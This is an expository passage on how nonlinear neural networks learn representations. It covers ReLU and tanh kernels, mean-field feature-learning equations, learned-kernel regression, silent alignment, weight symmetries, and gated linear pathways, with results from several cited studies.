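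The four inputs of the running example all have length √5, so the formula applies to them after rescaling. A's cosines with A, B, C and D are 1, 0.6, −0.6 and −1, and a wide ReLU layer turns them into 1, 0.68, 0.08 and 0. The kernel's eigenvalues along the first and second coordinates are 1.6 and 0.4, the same 4:1 ratio as at the input. The kernel also has an eigenvalue of 0.24 along a new direction, the product of the two coordinates. This product groups A with D and B with C, a grouping that no linear layer can represent.

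The CKA between this ReLU layer and the raw inputs is still 0.99 because the new direction adds little variance. That direction nevertheless allows a ReLU network to learn tasks that a linear network cannot.

Depth also matters more than in lazy linear networks, where every layer has the same kernel as the input. Each random ReLU layer applies κ again, so the representations of two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. In the running example, the second layer changes the ratio from 4:1 to 4:1.16 without any learning.

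Tanh behaves differently because it is an odd function (tanh(−u) = −tanh(u)). A tanh network without bias terms gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs such as A and D, so it cannot give them the same nonzero output. Its lazy kernel has no product direction in the running example. The ratio of the two coordinates is close to 4:1 when the weights are small and approaches 4:1.7 when the weights are large enough to saturate every unit.

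### When the linear kernel is a good guide

For small cosines, κ(c) is approximately 1/π + c/2 + c²/(2π). If every pair of different inputs is nearly perpendicular, one can drop the last term, and the table of kernel values becomes

(1/π)11ᵀ + ½Kx + (½ − 1/π)I,

where Kx has ones on its diagonal. The last part is there because an input's similarity to itself is 1, not the 0.82 that the first two parts give.

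If only the readout learns, the constant acts as an intercept and the diagonal part acts as a ridge. The network then makes the same predictions for new inputs as linear ridge regression with a ridge of 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, even if it has fitted its noisy training targets exactly.

The input covariance determines how accurate this approximation is. Two random Gaussian inputs typically have a cosine of about 1/√D, where D is the effective dimension. The neglected term is about 2% of the linear term when D is 200 and 14% when D is 5. A lazy ReLU network therefore behaves more like a linear network when its inputs vary in many directions than when a few directions account for most of the variance.

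The number of examples matters too, because many small entries can add up. 200 equally varying coordinates have about 20,000 pairwise products. The kernel needs on the order of 20,000 examples to learn functions built from these products, but only a few hundred to start learning linear functions. Between these two sample sizes, the linear theory is a good guide to what the network learns.

The linear approximation can fail on clustered data, even in many dimensions. Two inputs in the same cluster might have a cosine of 0.9, which ReLU turns into 0.91, while the linear formula underestimates it as 0.77. If the target depends only on products of coordinates, the linear part of the kernel is useless for learning it, even if it approximates the similarities accurately.

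### Mean-field equations with a nonlinearity

When γ0 is above zero, a wide network's kernels move during training, and the nonlinearity changes the equations for a typical unit. In a linear network, Bordelon and Pehlevan described the unit by h = u + γ0Cg and g = r + γ0Dh. The nonlinear version is

h = u + γ0Cg

g = φ′(h)z, with z = r + γ0Dφ(h),

where φ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function. The feature kernel is now the average product of φ(h) for two inputs at two times. The slope makes the backward signal g depend on the input as well. For ReLU the slope is 1 or 0, so a unit learns only from the inputs that activate it.

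The explicit formula for the linear kernels no longer applies, because h is not Gaussian and its covariance does not determine the average of φ(h)φ(h).

Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore estimate the averages by sampling. They start from a guess for the kernels, draw many random signals u and r with the matching covariances, and solve the equations for each draw. The average over the draws gives new kernels, which they blend with the old ones before drawing again. For three hidden layers this takes about 15 rounds.

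The method was tested on a tanh network with three hidden layers of 2,500 units, trained on ten images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The theory predicted the final kernels, how they changed during training, and the distribution of the units' weighted sums before and after training. In comparisons at other widths, agreement was nearly perfect from about 500 units per layer. The forward kernels deviated most from the theory in the later layers and the backward kernels in the earlier ones, because random variation accumulates in the direction each signal travels.

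The derivation assumes a smooth nonlinearity, but the theory also matched a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units. The weighted sums stayed nearly Gaussian when γ0 was small, but their distribution became lopsided, with a heavy tail, when γ0 was large.

Bordelon and Pehlevan tested convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, less directly. They did not solve the equations for these networks but tested one consequence of them, that networks of different widths should train alike at a fixed γ0. They trained networks with four hidden layers and either 250 or 500 channels on two CIFAR-10 classes. The test error and the last layer's alignment with the targets followed nearly the same course at both widths. A larger γ0 made learning faster and changed the kernel more. With six hidden layers, the kernels of deeper layers depended more on width. Increasing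 γ0, and with it the amount of feature learning, hardly changed the final accuracy of these six-layer networks.

The method is still heuristic, as it was for linear networks. But at γ0 = 1 it gives the same equations that Greg Yang and Edward Hu had derived with a different technique. The time needed to evaluate that technique exactly grows exponentially with the number of training steps.

### Kernel regression with a learned kernel

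A network whose final function is a kernel regression is easier to analyse because its predictions depend only on the targets and the similarities between inputs. Silent alignment produces such a function in linear networks with whitened inputs. Weight decay can produce one too, in both linear and ReLU networks.

Suppose that multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by that factor to the power m. For a ReLU network without biases, m is the number of weight matrices. Weight decay at rate λ then shrinks the output f at the rate λm, so the outputs on the training inputs follow

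df/dt = KΔ − λmf,

where K is the current neural tangent kernel and Δ = y − f. When training comes to rest, f = KΔ/(λm). The same relation holds for a new input x, so eliminating Δ gives

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λmI)⁻¹y,

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. This is ridge regression with the network's own final kernel. The calculation makes no use of linearity or width, so it counts as a nonlinear proof, although it assumes that training does come to rest. Without weight decay, both Δ and λ are zero after a perfect fit, and the relation places no constraint on f.

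*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* uses the mean-field equations to compute K for infinitely wide networks, and calls it the adaptive neural tangent kernel. It also derives an adaptive neural Bayesian kernel for networks trained with random noise until they sample from a posterior. This kernel is the feature kernel Φ of the last hidden layer, and the networks' predictions are those of ridge regression with Φ.

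Finding Φ requires the distribution of one unit's weighted sums h over the training inputs. In each layer it is proportional to

exp(−½λ hᵀΦ₋⁻¹h − ½φ(h)ᵀΦ̂φ(h)),

where Φ₋ is the kernel of the layer below, λ sets the strength of the prior, and Φ̂ carries the influence of the targets. In a linear network both terms are quadratic, so the distribution is Gaussian and the kernels follow from algebra. Otherwise one again has to sample. In the lazy limit Φ̂ vanishes, which leaves the fixed kernel.

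The paper compares these kernels with a two-layer network of 5,000 hidden units, trained on 300 images from two CIFAR-10 classes. When the network was trained with weight decay, regression with its final tangent kernel closely matched its predictions on test images. Without weight decay, the predictions did not match, which the calculation suggests could happen. The Bayesian kernel also matched the network trained with noise.

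In a further test on telling aeroplanes from cars, both learned kernels had a lower test error than the fixed ones once there were enough examples. Over a small range of low sample sizes, the fixed kernels did better because learning features led to overfitting. The paper also solved the mean-field equations for convolutional networks, and the predicted test errors closely matched those of two-layer networks with about 1,000 channels.

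The evidence for deep networks is weaker. For a five-layer ReLU network and 1,000 images, the solver started from the trained network's kernels plus some noise and returned to the trained kernels. This shows that the trained kernels are a stable solution of the equations, but not that the solver would reach them without starting near them. The kernels aligned more closely with the targets as γ0 increased, starting with the last layer.

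### Silent alignment on whitened and raw images

For nonlinear networks, the evidence for silent alignment, in which the tangent kernel takes its final shape before the error falls, comes from simulations. Atanasov and colleagues also argue that in a network with L layers and initial weights of scale σ, the gradients initially change faster than the loss, in relative terms, by a factor of order σ^(−L). They note that this is necessary for silent alignment but not sufficient, because the gradients could still be changing direction when the loss begins to fall.

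Their first experiment used a two-layer ReLU network and 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The kernel's alignment with the targets settled at about t = 50, whereas the error and the kernel's overall size began to change only around t = 300. Kernel regression with the final kernel reproduced the network's predictions on test images, but regression with the initial kernel did not. This comparison is a stronger test here than in a linear network, where both kernels would give the same function.

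The result was similar for a network with 100 hidden units trained on 1,000 whitened CIFAR-10 images. It also held for a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional image classifier with extra channels, trained on 100 whitened images with the optimiser Adam. The Wide-ResNet's kernel had almost finished aligning before it grew, and regression with the final kernel gave predictions that correlated strongly with the network's. Tanh networks trained on all ten classes of whitened digits learned in much the same way as linear ones.

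Whitening made these tests easier in a second way. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so whitening 1,000 training images makes them almost exactly perpendicular to each other. A wide ReLU layer's fixed kernel is closest to linear on perpendicular inputs.

To vary the whitening, Atanasov and colleagues raised the singular values of the image data to a power between 0 and 1. A power near 0 whitens the images, and a power of 1 leaves them unchanged. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. With data closer to the raw images, the error fell over several timescales, and the kernel's alignment kept changing while it fell. Regression with the final kernel matched the network less closely, though still much better than regression with the initial kernel did. This poorer match agrees with the linear theory, in which unequal variances force the first layer to turn while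 the error is falling.

### Symmetries that survive and symmetries that fail

ReLU breaks the rotation symmetry of linear hidden layers, because rotating the weighted sums before applying ReLU generally gives a different result from rotating after. Permuting the hidden units still leaves the network's function unchanged, as does multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

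In a ReLU network, gradient flow conserves only the diagonal of the imbalance matrix W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ. Each diagonal entry is the difference between the squared lengths of a unit's outgoing and incoming weights, and it is conserved because rescaling the unit in this way leaves the error unchanged. The proof that a balanced linear network's function determines its hidden similarities uses every entry of this matrix, so it fails for ReLU networks. Ziyin and Chuang's argument about gradient noise also holds only partly. Rescaling a single unit still leads to equal noise in its incoming and outgoing weights, but this does not determine the similarity matrix.

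The theorem that every local minimum is global also fails. If every hidden unit is inactive for every training input, the output is zero and stays zero after any small change in the weights, so the network is at a local minimum however badly it fits the targets.

A ReLU network's hidden representation can change greatly without changing how the network classifies its training images. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits from small initial weights, then changed its weights until the hidden activities for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class, but its exact outputs could change. When they made an elephant picture in a linear network, the outputs also stayed the same.

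They also used four transformations that preserve the outputs exactly on the training data:

- rescaling the units
- adding "nuisance" units with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights
- duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights
- changing the incoming weights along directions that never vary in the training images

These were enough to produce a similarity matrix that no longer reflected the task. In the extreme, adding enough nuisance units with large random incoming weights would make the fixed ReLU kernel dominate the learned similarities without changing the outputs.

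Braun and colleagues could not describe the full solution manifold of a ReLU network, so they tested their conclusions about noise by simulation. They trained networks from eight random initializations, applied the four transformations, and compared test errors. With almost no noise, none of the transformations raised the error, which agrees with the linear result that networks can generalise well with different representations. With noisy inputs, only the changes along unobserved directions raised the error.

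Noise in the weights produced the opposite pattern. Networks with rescaled, nuisance or duplicated units deteriorated faster than the original networks, while changes along unobserved directions made no difference. Duplicated units did the least damage of the three because two copies partly average out the noise in their incoming weights.

Part of this result has a simple proof. The readout of a ReLU network is still linear, so independent noise in the readout weights adds an expected error proportional to the total squared hidden activity, exactly as in a linear network. A nuisance unit increases that activity without improving the output. The effect of noise in the first layer has no exact formula like this, because the noise can switch units on or off.

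### Networks trained on separate samples

Umar and Laio repeated their noisy-data experiment with ReLU networks. They kept the linear teacher and the 200 inputs but used 20 hidden units. They again trained pairs of networks on independent samples and averaged over 50 repetitions. As in the linear case, less noise in the targets made the two networks' hidden layers more alike, and their similarity dipped at the interpolation threshold.

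However, the ReLU networks' threshold was near 4,000 examples, the number of first-layer weights, whereas a linear network's threshold is 200 examples whatever its width. The similarity also stayed above zero at the dip, at a level that depended on the noise. No formula predicts this level. In linear networks, the dip occurs because the fitted noise grows without limit, but this explanation does not apply to the ReLU networks because their error stayed finite.

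Umar and Laio also trained a linear and a ReLU network on the same data, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. The linear network had the lower error except near its own threshold. Yet neighbours in the ReLU layer predicted neighbours in the linear layer better than the reverse. From this they conclude that the ReLU network had learned the more informative representation despite its worse performance.

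The layers' different numbers of dimensions could explain much of this asymmetry. The linear network's hidden layer is effectively one-dimensional, while the ReLU layer can use up to 20 dimensions and may retain more of the input. Braun and colleagues found a similar asymmetry among linear networks.

For a more realistic test, Umar and Laio trained pairs of convolutional networks on non-overlapping sets of 100 to 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, with some of the training labels replaced by random ones. The networks' second-to-last layers were less similar when more labels were random, and the similarity again dipped near the interpolation threshold. Both networks in a pair started from the same initial weights, which may explain some of their similarity. Fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits gave similar results.

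### Tanh follows the targets, ReLU keeps the inputs

The nonlinearity can determine whether the hidden layer resembles the inputs or the targets. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer on inputs from four random clusters, two in each class. In tanh networks, the similarities between hidden representations came close to those between the targets, while ReLU networks preserved more of the differences between clusters in the same class. During training, other ways of dividing the clusters into pairs became easier to read from the ReLU layer and harder from the tanh layer.

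To explain this, they wrote down how gradient descent changes one unit's incoming weights w:

Δw ∝ Σᵢ εᵢ φ′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ,

where εᵢ is the error for cluster i multiplied by the unit's outgoing weight. In a linear network the slope φ′ is always 1. If the errors are equally large, all the weights then move along a single axis, the difference between the two classes, which is the direction of the input-output covariance.

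Suppose two clusters of the same class are perpendicular and a unit's weighted sums for them start at 0.1 and −0.1. In a linear network with a positive outgoing weight, both sums grow at the same rate, so the initial difference soon becomes small relative to them. With ReLU, the second cluster does not activate the unit and so does not affect its weights. Only the first sum grows, and the unit specialises in the first cluster. With tanh, the larger sum reaches the flat part of the curve first and then grows more slowly, so the smaller one catches up.

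The feature of the nonlinearity that matters most is that it levels off at both ends. Alleman and colleagues found that a ReLU that levels off above 1 behaved almost exactly like tanh, even though it is zero for negative inputs. Shifting an ordinary ReLU so that it was linear around zero made the hidden layer only modestly more like the targets.

They then varied the arrangement of the inputs, from classes that a linear boundary could easily separate to clusters that formed a square with each class on opposite corners, like the grouping of A with D and B with C. Neither type of network reproduced the target similarities for the square, because one layer cannot do so. But once the classes were even slightly separable, tanh networks largely discarded the rest of the input structure, while ReLU networks changed gradually. Adding more noise to the training inputs made tanh networks behave more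 like ReLU networks.

The difference between tanh and ReLU networks persisted in random tasks with up to 32 clusters and in networks with five or ten hidden layers. It also appeared in a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 trained on photographs, though the size of the difference varied. These results come from simulations, and the explanation of the weight changes assumes fixed outgoing weights and equal errors across clusters. Separate runs with trainable outgoing weights produced essentially the same outcome. Two networks with the same data, task and accuracy can therefore have different similarity matrices because one uses tanh and the other ReLU.

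### Linear pathways inside a ReLU network

The linear theory can still describe a ReLU network exactly if each unit responds to a fixed set of inputs throughout training. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, use this to calculate how some ReLU networks learn. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum multiplied by a gate, which is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Units whose gates are 1 for the same inputs form a linear pathway, which learns from covariances computed over only those inputs.

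The speed of learning then follows from the same singular values as in a linear network. One task has four inputs, whose first two coordinates are each ±1. The target is 1 if these coordinates differ and −1 if they agree. A third coordinate is Δ when they differ and −Δ when they agree, so a linear boundary can also solve the task unless Δ is zero.

Suppose one pathway handles both positive inputs, (1, −1, Δ) and (−1, 1, Δ), and another handles both negative ones. The first two coordinates cancel within each pathway, so its input-output covariance has length Δ/2. If each input has its own pathway, nothing cancels, and the length is √(2 + Δ²)/4. The separate pathways therefore learn faster when Δ is below √(2/3), or about 0.82.

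In simulations with 128 hidden units and small initial weights, the ReLU network always learned the faster of the two solutions, so it learned a nonlinear solution to many tasks that a linear boundary could solve. The training data's covariances, computed separately for each pathway, predict which solution it learns.

In a larger task, the network receives an item and one of three contexts and has to produce the item's features. Some features apply in every context and others in only one. Jarvis and colleagues found one group of units that was active in every context and three selective groups that were each active in two of the three. No unit was active in just one context, though one might expect a group for each. With four or five contexts, the selective groups were active in all but one.

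Neuroscientists call such responses to combinations of variables mixed selectivity. They arise here because a pathway that learns from more of the data has a larger singular value and so learns faster. The preferences of single units in a linear network don't have this meaning.

The calculated learning curves closely matched those of the trained ReLU networks. The calculation makes the usual assumptions that the inputs and the task share axes within each pathway and that the weights align with those axes. The proof that only this grouping matches the ReLU network rules out all but two candidates by argument and relies on simulation to choose between the remaining two.

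The agreement was less exact with a second hidden layer. All the units in the first layer stayed active for every input, so the layer remained linear, and the selective groups appeared in the second layer. The timing of the drops in error varied across 100 runs because the weights did not always align with the same axes early in training.

Every ReLU network has an exact gated counterpart, which can be built by copying its gates. But the copy is easier to understand only if it needs just a few pathways. For a network trained on natural images, the copy could need almost as many pathways as the network has units, and the network's gates may change during training.
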